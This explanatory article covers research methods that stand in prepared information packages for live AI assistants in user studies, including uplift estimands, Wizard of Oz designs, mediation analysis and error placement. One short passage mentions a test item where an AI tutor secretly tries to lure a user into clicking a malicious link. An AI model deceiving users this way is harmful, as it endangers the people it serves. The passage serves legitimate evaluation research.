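# Simulating AI assistance in user studies with prepared information instead of a live system

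## What it means to replace an AI assistant with prepared information

Simulating AI assistance with prepared information is an experimental method for estimating how an AI system would change what people can do, without letting them use the system. Researchers prepare in advance what the system would tell a user, such as an answer, an explanation, quoted evidence or a confidence score. They show this material to only some participants and treat the difference in performance between the two groups as an estimate of the assistant's effect. The method is simple to run and lets researchers closely control what people read. However, it leaves out much of what a person does when using an assistant, such as deciding to ask, wording the question and following up.

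### A claim about Neptune

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 80 paid online participants each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half of the claims were false. One claim was that only one spacecraft has ever visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Sixteen participants saw only the claims. Another sixteen also saw a short paragraph about each claim, which the researchers had earlier obtained from ChatGPT. In the Neptune paragraph, ChatGPT called the claim true, named Voyager 2 and its flyby of August 1989, and gave the number of known moons as 14. Participants who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly, compared with 74% for those who also saw the paragraphs.

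The researchers wrote the prompt, gave ChatGPT relevant Wikipedia passages and saved its output for the second group to read, so nobody in that group used ChatGPT directly. Each saved paragraph is an information package, meaning text, labels, evidence or scores that researchers prepare in advance to stand for what an AI system would tell the participant. An "arm" is a group of trial participants who share one condition. The people who received the paragraphs formed a fixed-information arm, because they could not ask ChatGPT questions or steer its answers. The people who saw only the claims formed a control arm, which gets neither the AI nor its information. Si and colleagues had no live arm, in which participants would have had a working chatbot and decided for themselves what to ask it.

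The gap of 15 percentage points measures uplift, the change in human performance that access to AI causes, relative to a stated control. The size of the uplift depends on that control. Another sixteen people in the same study got ten Wikipedia passages per claim and no AI text, and they judged 73% of the claims correctly. People who got the ChatGPT paragraph scored one point higher than that group, a difference that was not statistically significant, but they took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. Since most people without an AI assistant still have a search engine, the one-point figure is probably closer to what a reader wants to know.

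"Uplift" has other meanings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI safety institute associates it with harmful tasks and bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for differences between successive model versions.

A difference between arms can be treated as an effect only if people were assigned to the arms at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except what the researchers gave them. An experiment on political news shows how a comparison without it can mislead. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 headlines, half true and half false, to 2,159 Americans. One randomly chosen group saw a ChatGPT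 fact-check under every headline, another could reveal the same text by clicking a button, and a control arm saw headlines alone. Among people with the button, belief in false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly judged false was 29 points higher when they opened the fact-check than when they left it closed. This difference doesn't show that accurate fact-checks made people believe false headlines, because people chose which ones to open and may have opened them for stories they already believed. The randomly assigned groups, compared as wholes, did not differ significantly in how well they told true headlines from false ones.

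### From a fixed text to a live system

An information package is one of several substitutes for a working assistant. They differ in how much they leave for the participant to do.

| Substitute | What the participant still does | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Reads it, weighs it, answers | Deciding to ask, wording the question, following up |
| Scripted help on request | Also decides whether to look | Wording the question, following up |
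| Hidden human operator | Also words the question and follows up | The machine's own knowledge, mistakes and speed |
| Live system | All of the above | The researcher's control over what each person reads |

In the least interactive designs, participants don't even write the question. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants looked at a smartphone screenshot of one user query and one chatbot reply, then rated the reply's accuracy and their trust in it. This is a sensible way to test whether a row of source icons changes trust, but it provides little evidence of how well people would do if they used the chatbot themselves.

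Other fixed-text designs come closer to measuring performance. Google DeepMind researchers built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects evidence, reasons about it and gives a verdict with a confidence level. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) showed human raters different parts of that output. Raters in the control group could research online, so the study compared the AI's help with ordinary searching. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, showing only search results and quoted evidence worked best, while adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made people rely on it too much. A live chatbot delivers all of this in one reply, which would make it hard to tell which part caused the over-reliance.

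Scripted help on request lets participants decide whether to consult it, as they would with a live assistant. DeVerna and colleagues, for example, gave participants a button that opened a fact-check. About half opened the fact-check for nearly every headline and the rest for only a handful, so two participants in the same arm could read quite different amounts of the material.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used three of these designs with nearly the same task. They asked people about obscure visual details in films, such as the vehicle a character drives, and let them decline to answer. They picked details that the AI almost always got wrong. In the first study, participants could query a live model, and they declined 6% of questions, against 36% in the control arm. In the second, people who asked for advice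 received one of three wrong answers that the researchers had generated beforehand, and the share of questions declined was 3%, against 44% in the control arm. In a later study, the advice appeared without participants asking for it, and when no money was at stake they declined 1% of questions, against 35% in the control arm.

The studies all found a very large effect, but they don't prove that live and prepared advice have the same effect. Each study drew its own sample, and nobody assigned people at random to the live or the prepared version. The control arms alone differed by up to nine points. Switching to prepared answers also changed more than the interaction, since the live tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests and the prepared answers always arrived. A moderate difference between live and prepared advice could easily have gone undetected.

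Some designs don't fit neatly into the table. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants believed that an autonomous AI was doing the task alongside them, while a hidden confederate played recorded messages in a robotic voice and a fixed order. The setup resembles a hidden-operator study, but nothing a participant said could change the content, so in substance it is an information package delivered by voice. Researchers can also control much of the content of a live conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants held real conversations with a language model about five questions, but the researchers had instructed the model which answer to argue for.

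### The hidden operator

Researchers had people play the computer long before chatbots. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) traces the practice to a 1971 test of a self-service airline ticket kiosk. Green and Wei-Haas (1985), in *The Wizard of Oz*, place its formal beginnings in Alphonse Chapanis's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, where researchers in 1975 spoke of the "experimenter in the loop". IBM gave the first public presentation in 1981. John Gould and colleagues wanted to know whether people would like a typewriter that took dictation, but according to the abstract of *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, speech recognition was not yet good enough to build one. So people dictated into a microphone, and a skilled typist in another room typed their words. In a Johns Hopkins study of a chequebook program, participants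 read out standard phrases to "train" a voice recogniser that was really an experimenter at a keyboard.

The name came from Jeff Kelley, a doctoral student in the same laboratory, who recalls coining it around 1980. In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* (2018), Kelley also recalls that a literal curtain hid the experimenter. The original paper, *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984), describes how Kelley built a calendar program that accepted plain typed English. At first there was no language software, and the experimenter did all the interpreting. Kelley used what people had typed to write a first version, then let 15 more participants use it, stepping in where it failed and adding their words and phrasings after each session. Once the program needed little help, Kelley stopped stepping in. Six new participants then used it unaided, and it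 handled between 86% and 97% of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly one counts a mistake.

Kelley needed participants' own sentences. Good, Whiteside and colleagues collected people's spontaneous commands in the same way for an email program, with a hidden operator translating whatever the software did not accept. Prepared text could not have produced this data, because participants don't type anything to it.

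*Wizard of Oz Studies* (Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg, 1993) makes the best case for having a person simulate the computer. People adjust their language to whoever they think is listening, and they talk to computers differently than to people. Transcripts of human conversation are therefore a poor guide to how people will address a machine. Transcripts from existing machines are not much better, since users have already adapted to those machines' limits. A human operator, however, imitates a computer poorly, because people type slowly, misspell words and contradict themselves. The study therefore gave its operator menus of ready-made replies, including about 40 pages for a simulated travel agency. Some set-ups took 20 to 40 pilot runs before the researchers were satisfied.

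Slow or sloppy operators can distort the results. *Listening typewriter simulation studies* (1990) partly repeated Gould's work with a machine shorthand system, because a typist cannot keep up with free speech. It also varied whether participants knew that the recogniser was a simulation. Kelley reports that no participant seriously doubted that they were using a computer, despite its spelling errors. By contrast, *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) excluded from its analysis 13 participants, about one in ten, who suspected they were dealing with a human, mostly after a typo or a long pause.

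An information package can reproduce an AI assistant's exact words, but participants can't interact with it, so they read answers to questions they never asked. In a Wizard of Oz study, participants do ask their own questions, but a hidden operator answers them, so the quality of the answers depends on the operator rather than the AI.

### Why researchers use a substitute

Gould's reason still applies whenever the system does not exist. DeVerna and colleagues imitated a fact-checking tool that a social media platform might one day build, so they could test the idea without building it. Similarly, when a developer restricts access to a model, a researcher who has access can collect the model's answers and show them to participants who could never have an account.

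Prepared information also has the advantage that everyone in a study arm can read the same thing. A live model may give two people different answers to the same question, and people rarely ask the same question. If one participant then does better than another, the cause might be the person, the wording or chance. With a fixed text, the researcher at least knows what each person was shown.

Prepared information lets researchers control how often the assistant is wrong. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who read a wrong ChatGPT paragraph judged only 35% of those claims correctly, compared with 49% for people with no paragraph, so the average benefit depends heavily on how often the package is wrong. A live model may not make the errors a study needs. Marcoccia and colleagues used Step 3.5 Flash because it failed almost all of their film questions. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini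 3.5 Flash all missed the hardest question but often got the others right. Researchers who rely on a live model's mistakes to study how people respond to bad advice will have fewer mistakes to work with as models improve. Preparing the errors in advance solves this, but the researcher then chooses the error rate, so the results cannot show how often a real user would be misled.

Live models also change while a study is running. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists mid-study updates among the threats to a valid comparison and advises researchers to pin the model version. A saved text is even safer, but it becomes outdated. The packages of Si and colleagues and of DeVerna and colleagues came from 2023 versions of ChatGPT, and the version that DeVerna and colleagues used confirmed only 3 of 20 true headlines. Few people would choose an assistant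 that performed this way today. A saved text also doesn't stop participants in the control arm from secretly using a chatbot.

Prepared information also makes a study cheaper and easier to run. An online survey can show the same paragraphs to two thousand people about as easily as to two hundred. In a live trial, researchers have to keep a system running, deal with failed requests, and record and read conversations that all differ. They will often need more participants too, because those differences add noise.

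These reasons all concern convenience or control, and they leave open whether a study using the substitute gives the right answer. It may come close for the tool DeVerna and colleagues had in mind, since the finished product would itself be a fixed paragraph under a headline. A chatbot is different because someone wondering about Neptune might ask it a vaguer question, argue with the reply, or never think to ask at all. When does showing people the information have the same effect as giving them the assistant?

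## What the study estimates and what it leaves out

Whether prepared information can stand in for an assistant depends on which effects one compares. Statisticians describe such effects with potential outcomes, which are the results a person would get under each condition, including conditions the person never experiences. A trial reveals only one of these results per person. But because it assigns people to arms at random, the average result in each arm is a fair estimate of how everyone would have done under that arm's condition.

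Here a potential outcome needs two labels. Let Y(channel, information) be a person's score when certain information reaches them through a certain channel. The channel is "none" in the control arm, "fixed" in the fixed-information arm and "live" in the live arm. The information is whatever text the AI system contributes, whether or not the person believes it. In the fixed-information arm this text is the package, which the researchers chose. In the live arm it is the person's own session with the assistant, and nobody chose that in advance. Taking averages over people, one can then define:

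Fixed-information effect = Y(fixed, package) − Y(none, none)

Live effect = Y(live, own session) − Y(none, none)

Gap = live effect − fixed-information effect = Y(live, own session) − Y(fixed, package)

Each of these is an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. In a hypothetical trial, 40% of the control arm answer correctly, compared with 70% of people who read a package and 55% of people who use the live assistant. The fixed-information effect is 30 percentage points, the live effect is 15 and the gap is −15. Researchers who ran only the control and package arms would report twice the live assistant's actual benefit.

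The control arm's score does not affect the gap between the two effects, because it is subtracted from both, but it does affect their ratio. If the control arm had scored 50%, the effects would have been 20 and 5 points. The gap would still have been −15 points, but the package would have looked four times as helpful as the assistant. The gap in points is therefore the safer figure to report. Measuring it requires randomly assigning people to the package or the assistant within one trial, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not do.

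### Whose question the package answers

An assistant provides information only when somebody asks, so describing a package as the information the system would provide leaves out who is asking and what they ask. One person checking the Neptune claim might paste all of it into ChatGPT, while another might ask only how many moons the planet has and learn nothing about spacecraft. They would read different texts, and each could fairly say that ChatGPT had told them what they read.

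Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they study surgery. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write the outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k is the version of it, such as the surgeon who operates. The effect of surgery by the best surgeon is a valid quantity, but the best surgeon can't operate on everyone. A patient who can't choose the surgeon will care more about the average effect across the surgeons actually working.

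A package that an expert prompter builds contains what someone very good at elicitation would obtain. Elicitation is the skill of getting useful information out of an AI system through what one asks and tells it. A package drawn from ordinary users' sessions is closer to what an average user would obtain. Trials of the two packages have different estimands, so a trial of one does not estimate the effect of the other, however many participants it has.

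A researcher who decides to show readers ordinary users' sessions must still choose between showing everyone the same typical session and showing each reader a different one picked at random. If one session in five contains a decisive fact, the typical session will lack it, but a fifth of the people who read random sessions will see it. A similar choice arises in research that VanderWeele and Hernan discuss, on how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. Researchers could assume that everyone who exercises less would do exactly 30 minutes, or they could assign each of them a duration picked at random from similar people who already exercise enough.

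The right choice depends on what the result is for. In interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one complained that people conflate how well users can do a task with AI today and how well they could do it after a few more years of practice with the same model. An expert-built package is more relevant to performance after that practice, but it doesn't estimate it directly, because skilled future users would still have to question the model themselves and could ask follow-up questions that readers of a package can't.

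The effect of a live assistant also depends on when it is measured. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a claim such as "treatment is better than control" always refers to the current way of deciding who gets which version of the treatment. For an assistant, that is how people prompt it now.

### Splitting the gap into three differences

To see where a gap comes from, imagine two conditions that lie between the live assistant and the package. In one, people read their own session without having taken part in it. This can't happen in practice, but one can still define it: the text is exactly what that person would have obtained from the live assistant. In the other, people read the session of a random stranger who used the assistant for the same task. Adding and subtracting the average scores for these two conditions gives:

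Gap = [Y(live, own session) − Y(fixed, own session)]
+ [Y(fixed, own session) − Y(fixed, stranger's session)]
+ [Y(fixed, stranger's session) − Y(fixed, package)]

The added terms cancel, so the equation holds for any scores and needs no assumption about how people learn. We can call the three brackets the interaction difference, the fit difference and the content difference.

The interaction difference is what people gain or lose by holding a conversation themselves instead of reading its transcript. It includes the effort of typing, the waiting, and any benefit of working out what to ask. It does not include the extra facts that follow-up questions bring out, because people who only read the transcript get those too.

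The fit difference is whether people's own sessions suit them better than a stranger's would. Someone who doesn't know what a flyby is may ask the assistant, and the explanation will help that person more than it would help an astronomer. Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, show that differences of this kind are covariances. In the simplest case, a session either contains a key fact or lacks it. Let M be 1 for people whose own session would contain the fact and 0 for everyone else, and let B be how much a person's score would rise from reading it. When people read their own sessions, the average gain is the average of M × B. When they read strangers' sessions, the presence of the fact has nothing to do with who is reading, so the average gain is the average of M times the average of B. Therefore:

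Fit difference = average(M × B) − average(M) × average(B) = Cov(M, B)

The fit difference is positive if the people who would get the fact from the chatbot are also the people who need it. A small example from Yu and colleagues, adapted to chatbots, shows the reverse. Half of the users are experienced and would get the fact, but they already know it. The other half are novices who would go from wrong to right if they read the fact, but they never ask for it. Nobody benefits from reading their own session. Reading a stranger's session helps a quarter of users, because half are novices and half of those novices get an experienced user's session. The fit difference is therefore −25 points, even though every reader sees output that real users obtained.

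Covariances like this can be large in real data. Yu and colleagues analysed Moving to Opportunity, a US trial that offered housing vouchers to families in poor neighbourhoods, and estimated the vouchers' effect on a mental health score at 0.084. When they replaced each family's neighbourhood poverty and number of moves with a random draw from similar families in the same arm, the estimate fell to 0.002. They call these figures purely illustrative, and housing vouchers are very different from chatbots. But the example does show that replacing people's own circumstances with those of similar people can remove nearly all of an effect.

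The content difference is how much more or less useful an average session transcript is to read than the package. An expert's package will usually have fewer errors and dead ends. A transcript is also longer and messier than a prepared paragraph, so the content difference reflects length and layout as well as facts.

### What a replay arm can separate

In a replay arm, or yoked arm, each participant reads the recorded session of someone in the live arm. If researchers pair readers with sessions at random, the arm's average score estimates Y(fixed, stranger's session). Suppose the invented trial had a replay arm in which 58% of participants answered correctly.

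| Comparison | Invented scores | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Live effect: live minus control | 55 − 40 | 15 |
| Fixed-information effect: package minus control | 70 − 40 | 30 |
| Gap: live minus package | 55 − 70 | −15 |
| Interaction and fit together: live minus replay | 55 − 58 | −3 |
| Content: replay minus package | 58 − 70 | −12 |

Most of the gap comes from the content of the sessions. Users got less helpful material from the assistant than the researchers put in the package, and people who only read those sessions also did worse as a result. A better chat interface would not recover those 12 points unless it changed what people asked or how the assistant replied.

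The remaining −3 is the sum of the interaction and fit differences, which this trial cannot separate. Holding the conversation could have lowered scores by 3 points, with fit making no difference. The result would be the same if holding the conversation raised scores by 7 points but people lost 10 because their own sessions suited them less well than a stranger's would have.

Dividing the −3 would require the scores of people who read their own sessions fresh. Nobody can collect those scores, because a person's session doesn't exist until they have taken part in it, and by then they can't read it fresh. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes the same obstacle in medicine. A drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The only way to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken on the drug is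 to give that patient the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with observing that researchers would have to test the same people twice, and could not use two separate groups instead, however carefully they randomised them.

A larger sample therefore doesn't solve the problem, though detecting a small difference such as −3 requires a large sample. Pairing readers with strangers of similar experience helps somewhat, because Yu and colleagues' general formula then leaves only the covariance among people with the same background.

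### Why the error has no fixed sign

In the invented trial, the result of the package study is an upper limit on how well real users would do with a live system. Participants get good information without having to ask for it, while live users have to ask and can do much worse as a result.

But people given a package also can't get any information its author left out. Someone who reads that Voyager 2 flew past Neptune in 1989 may half remember a second probe and distrust the paragraph, while a chatbot user with the same doubt can ask about it. Follow-up questions also let people get an explanation at their own level, or tell the assistant what they have already tried. If these advantages outweigh the effort of asking, a package study underestimates how much the assistant helps. In another invented trial, the control arm might score 40%, the package arm 50%, the replay arm 53% and the live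 arm 62%. The live arm then scores 12 points higher than the package arm, with 3 points coming from content and 9 from interaction and fit together.

The parts of the gap can also cancel out. If the package and live arms both score 55% and the replay arm scores 45%, the gap is zero because +10 points for interaction and fit offset −10 for content. A better package, or users with more practice, would make the package and live scores differ, so researchers could be misled if they concluded from the zero gap that packages are a reliable substitute for this kind of task.

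The result from a prepared package is certain to be an upper bound on the benefit of live assistance if the package helps every reader at least as much as their own session would and taking part in the conversation adds nothing beyond its words. Both conditions are plausible for a short factual question, where an expert can fit everything relevant into a paragraph, but much less plausible for a long task in which what people need to know depends on where they got stuck.

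A replay arm doesn't guarantee that the estimated effect has the right sign either. Yu and colleagues changed one parameter in a simple simulation and produced cases where the effect went in one direction with people's own values of the intermediate variable and in the opposite direction with values drawn at random from other people.

### Controlled and natural effects

Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that splits effects this way. It estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Here the cause is access to the assistant, and the mediator is the information people get. A package study measures something slightly different from the part of the assistant's effect that passes through information.

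The simplest quantity in this field is the controlled direct effect. *A Unification of Mediation and Interaction* (VanderWeele, 2014) defines it as Y1m − Y0m, the effect of switching the exposure from 0 to 1 while an intervention fixes the mediator at m. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the idea to a 1986 paper in which Robins considered whether a first treatment would still matter if everyone received a second one. In the notation used here, it is Y(live, m) − Y(fixed, m), where every participant gets the same text m and only the channel changes. It resembles the interaction difference, except that the text is prescribed instead of coming from each person's own session. To measure it, researchers would have to script the assistant so that everyone in the live arm got the same words, which would leave little of the live interaction.

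A package study does the reverse, changing the information and leaving out the conversation. As with a controlled direct effect, the researcher prescribes the mediator's value, and the result can depend heavily on the value chosen. Pearl contrasts this with natural effects, in which people keep the value they would have had anyway. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug has a direct effect if the researcher prescribes aspirin, but not if aspirin stays at the patient's usual untreated level, which is zero. Similarly, a package about Neptune's moons can greatly help someone who would never think to ask a chatbot about them, while access to the chatbot does nothing for that person.

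Pearl also defines a natural indirect effect, which is the effect of withholding the drug but giving patients as much aspirin as they would have taken on the drug. The equivalent here is the effect of withholding the assistant but giving people the text they would have got from it, which is Y(fixed, own session) − Y(none, none). Researchers probably mean this effect when they say that a study isolates the effect of the information. However, a package study gives people text the researchers prepared, and a replay arm gives them text from a stranger's session.

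The stranger's version closely resembles what statisticians call an interventional effect. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains that natural effects use each individual's own mediator value, while interventional effects only make the mediator's distribution match across the group. Researchers often confuse the two. Yu and colleagues cite a review of 16 applied studies that estimated interventional effects, all of which contained statements that blurred the difference.

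Giving participants the same text a chatbot would have given them counts as the same treatment only under a further assumption, which *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* calls causal consistency. In practice, this means that receiving a treatment has the same result as choosing it. In the paper's breastfeeding example, mothers who choose to start may continue for longer than mothers who start because a study told them to, so "starting" is not the same treatment for both. Similarly, someone who finds an answer in a prepared package may read it less carefully than someone who wanted that answer and asked a chatbot for it.

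### What to call the result

Because the invented trial used random assignment, we can attribute its 30-point effect to what the treatment group received. Whether that treatment counts as AI assistance is a question of construct validity. The term comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out how to show that a test measures the intended trait. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, apply the idea to whole experiments, asking whether the particular participants, settings, treatments and outcome measures justify conclusions about the general categories they represent.

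Paskov and colleagues list an ill-defined treatment as one threat to construct validity, such as a language model that updates during a study. A prepared information package has nearly the opposite problem. The treatment is precisely defined because everyone reads the same words, but reading them is a different activity from using an assistant.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls a sound causal estimate on a badly chosen outcome measure "a credible answer to the wrong question", and a badly chosen treatment can cause the same problem. The paper also gives researchers a template sentence with slots for the population and task, the AI access condition, the size of the effect, the human outcome, the comparison and the study period. For the study by Si and colleagues, it might read, "Among paid online participants judging 20 claims, reading a paragraph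 that researchers had obtained from ChatGPT with the help of Wikipedia passages raised accuracy by 15 points in one sitting, compared with seeing the claims alone." The access condition is the hardest slot to fill in because these participants had no access to ChatGPT. Writing "access to ChatGPT raised accuracy by 15 points" would claim an effect of live use, which the study did not test.

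## Preparing the information: source, accuracy and selection

An information package can stand in for an assistant only if it resembles what the assistant would have given people. Before participants arrive, researchers pick a source, write prompts, decide how many outputs to collect, select cases and answers, edit the text and save it. Any of these choices can make the package more or less helpful than the assistant.

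### Where the text comes from

Researchers can save real model output, have experts write text and label it as AI, or invent the advice. Real output at least contains mistakes that some system makes. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, gave medical trainees predictions about lung scans from a commercial system trained on more than 40,000 patient cases. A person making up errors would struggle to guess which scans the system would get wrong.

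When experts prepare the material, its errors are limited to those they think of. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulation in which physicians treated six sepsis patients and received AI recommendations, some of them unsafe. Three doctors on the research team designed the cases and first tested them on other doctors, who agreed with them 93% of the time about what was safe. This agreement suggests that the planned errors were errors, but it does not show that an AI would make them.

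Invented advice gives researchers the most control. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged whether defendants were guilty, with support from a supposed AI. The researchers deliberately put errors in its advice to test whether people resist bad advice better if they commit to a judgment before seeing it. This test doesn't require a real system, but the number and kind of errors aren't based on one.

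People might also respond differently to the same text when it is labelled as AI output. In *Do as AI say*, physicians received diagnostic advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human, and they often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice whatever its stated source. This slightly eases the concern about mislabelled text, but believing that an AI is helping can affect performance in other ways.

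### Writing prompts and sampling outputs

When the prepared information is real model output, the prompt is another source of bias. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini for its two most likely answers to each question, with a brief explanation of each, and told it to search the web or run code where necessary. Few ordinary users would ask for this. The prompt also means that at least one of the two suggestions is wrong whenever a question has only one right answer.

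A prompt can even lead a model to miss the question. Xu and colleagues tested another kind of help, in which GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, passed the ones it was unsure about to participants and combined the answers. In one item, participants had to decide whether an AI tutor was behaving suspiciously. The tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link, but GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about the tutor's behaviour. The final answer was wrong on all 17 deception questions in this part of the test. A prompt that told the model to examine the assistant's behaviour might have done much better, so this failure is weak evidence about what GPT-5-mini could contribute.

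Because a model's answers vary, researchers must also decide how many outputs to collect. With only one output per question, the study uses whichever answer the model happened to give. Marcoccia and colleagues kept some variation by saving three answers and showing each person one at random. Jain and colleagues instead collected 50 outputs for every sentence their AI checked. They discarded those that failed an automatic format check, which left 33 on average, and took the most common verdict. From the outputs with that verdict, they displayed the one scored highest by a second model trained on people's preferences.

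This is a good way to build a fact-checker, but someone who asks a chatbot once gets a single output, which may be a poor one. The selected output will usually be better, which adds to what the previous section called the content difference. The procedure also produces information that no single answer contains. Jain and colleagues used the share of outputs that agreed on the verdict as the AI's confidence and showed it to participants in some conditions.

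### Selecting and editing

Choosing the cases matters as much as choosing the answers, because an AI's accuracy in a study depends on which cases it is given. In the lung cancer study, six clinical faculty members chose 30 scans, ten at each of three levels of difficulty, half of them malignant. The AI classified 25 correctly (83%), but it could have scored well above or below that with a different mix of scans.

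Researchers can also choose cases to match a target accuracy. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had participants predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, with help from a model that was 80% accurate on its test data. To preserve that rate, the researchers picked 40 cases of which the model got 8 wrong, and 10 practice cases of which it got 2 wrong. They also balanced the errors, so that the model's confidence was low in half of them and high in the rest. Unlike the 80% accuracy, this even split was the researchers' choice, and it affects how useful the confidence score appears.

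Editing tends to make text easier to use. The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built produced the same sections in the same order every time, and software confirmed that each quotation matched its web source word for word. A live chatbot may not offer a consistent format or verified quotations. Editing can also introduce mistakes. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the correct answer to every question from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared as Option 1. They think this is unlikely to have affected the results much, but a participant who noticed the pattern could have answered all of these questions correctly without knowing any science.

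### How the share of wrong answers changes the result

Suppose people judge 1,000 true-or-false claims and get 700 right on their own. An information package then gives them a verdict on every claim. When the verdict contradicts their view, they switch 60% of the time, whether or not the verdict is right. Assume for now that people are equally accurate on the claims the AI gets right and those it gets wrong.

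If the package is 90% accurate, it is right about 900 of the 1,000 claims. People would have got 270 of those wrong, and they correct 162 of them by switching to the package's answer. The package is wrong about the other 100 claims. People would have got 70 of those right, and they lose 42 of them by switching. Overall, their accuracy rises from 70% to 82%.

If the package is 60% accurate, it is right about 600 claims and wrong about 400. Without it, people would have misjudged 180 of the 600, and they now get 108 of those right. They would have judged 280 of the 400 correctly, and they now get 168 of those wrong. Their accuracy falls by 6 points to 64%, whereas it rose by 12 points at the other error rate with the same layout, style and readers.

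In general, let h be people's unaided accuracy, q the accuracy of the package and s the chance of switching after a disagreement. Then:

Effect = s × (q − h)

The package helps if it is more accurate than its readers and harms if it is less accurate. This rule is too pessimistic when readers can tell good advice from bad. Let u be the chance that someone who is wrong switches to right advice, and w the chance that someone who is right switches to wrong advice:

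Effect = q(1 − h)u − (1 − q)hw

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated these chances from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and misinformation detection. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, so w is 20%. For readers like the average person in these datasets, the 90% package would add about 8 points and the 60% package about half a point. The harm in the example therefore depends on readers being unable to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

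Wrong advice lowers accuracy much more in some studies than in others. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. In the lung cancer study, trainees who had AI help only during the test were right on about 77% of the scans that the AI classified correctly and 67% of those it got wrong. If these rates held, giving wrong advice on another tenth of the cases would lower accuracy by 6 percentage points for the inexperienced radiologists and about 1 for the trainees.

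The order of the errors may explain part of this contrast. Dratsch and colleagues made their first ten suggestions correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The trainees heard at the outset that the AI was not always correct. The two studies also used different tasks and different kinds of error, so comparing them can't show how much the order mattered. But readers form an opinion of the source as they go, so moving the same 12 errors from the end of a package to the start changes the treatment.

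A package can even be wrong nearly every time. When Marcoccia and colleagues gave people such advice about films, with no money at stake, correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Because the advice was wrong by design, the 18-point drop is not an estimate of how access to an AI affects people's accuracy.

### Which cases the errors fall on

Two packages of prepared information with the same number of errors can have different effects, depending on where the errors fall. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment that controlled both. Participants classified 60 simulated tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells, and one group also saw recommendations from a fictitious AI. The AI was right about 50 samples and wrong about the other ten, which were all the samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light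 cells. If the researchers had spread the ten errors evenly over the six kinds of sample, participants would have seen only one or two errors on each kind, and the AI would have looked slightly unreliable instead of biased.

Where the errors fall matters because people rely on advice more for some claims than for others. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 claims are easy and 500 are hard. People get 90% of the easy claims right unaided and switch after 20% of disagreements with the advice. They get 50% of the hard claims right unaided and switch after 80% of disagreements. Overall unaided accuracy is still 70%. Applying the formula s × (q − h) to each half gives the following results.

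| Accuracy of the package | Errors only on easy claims | Errors only on hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 83% |
| 60% | 83% | 59% |

People judge 83% of claims correctly whether the package is right 90% or 60% of the time. With the weaker package, they lose only 70 easy claims, because they mostly ignore its bad advice on those, and they gain 200 hard ones. Real results would be less extreme, since people who saw an AI fail on hundreds of obvious claims would soon stop listening to it. Still, a study that reports only the package's overall accuracy leaves out whether its errors fall on easy or hard claims, which can matter just as much.

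Confidence scores can have a similar effect by showing people which advice to ignore. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with 110 participants and five simulated conditions. In four of them, the AI was right 66% of the time, but the conditions differed in how well its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People's accuracy after advice rose from 67% to 78% across these four conditions. In the fifth, the AI was right only 55% of the time, and people again reached 78%. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the trend was clear.

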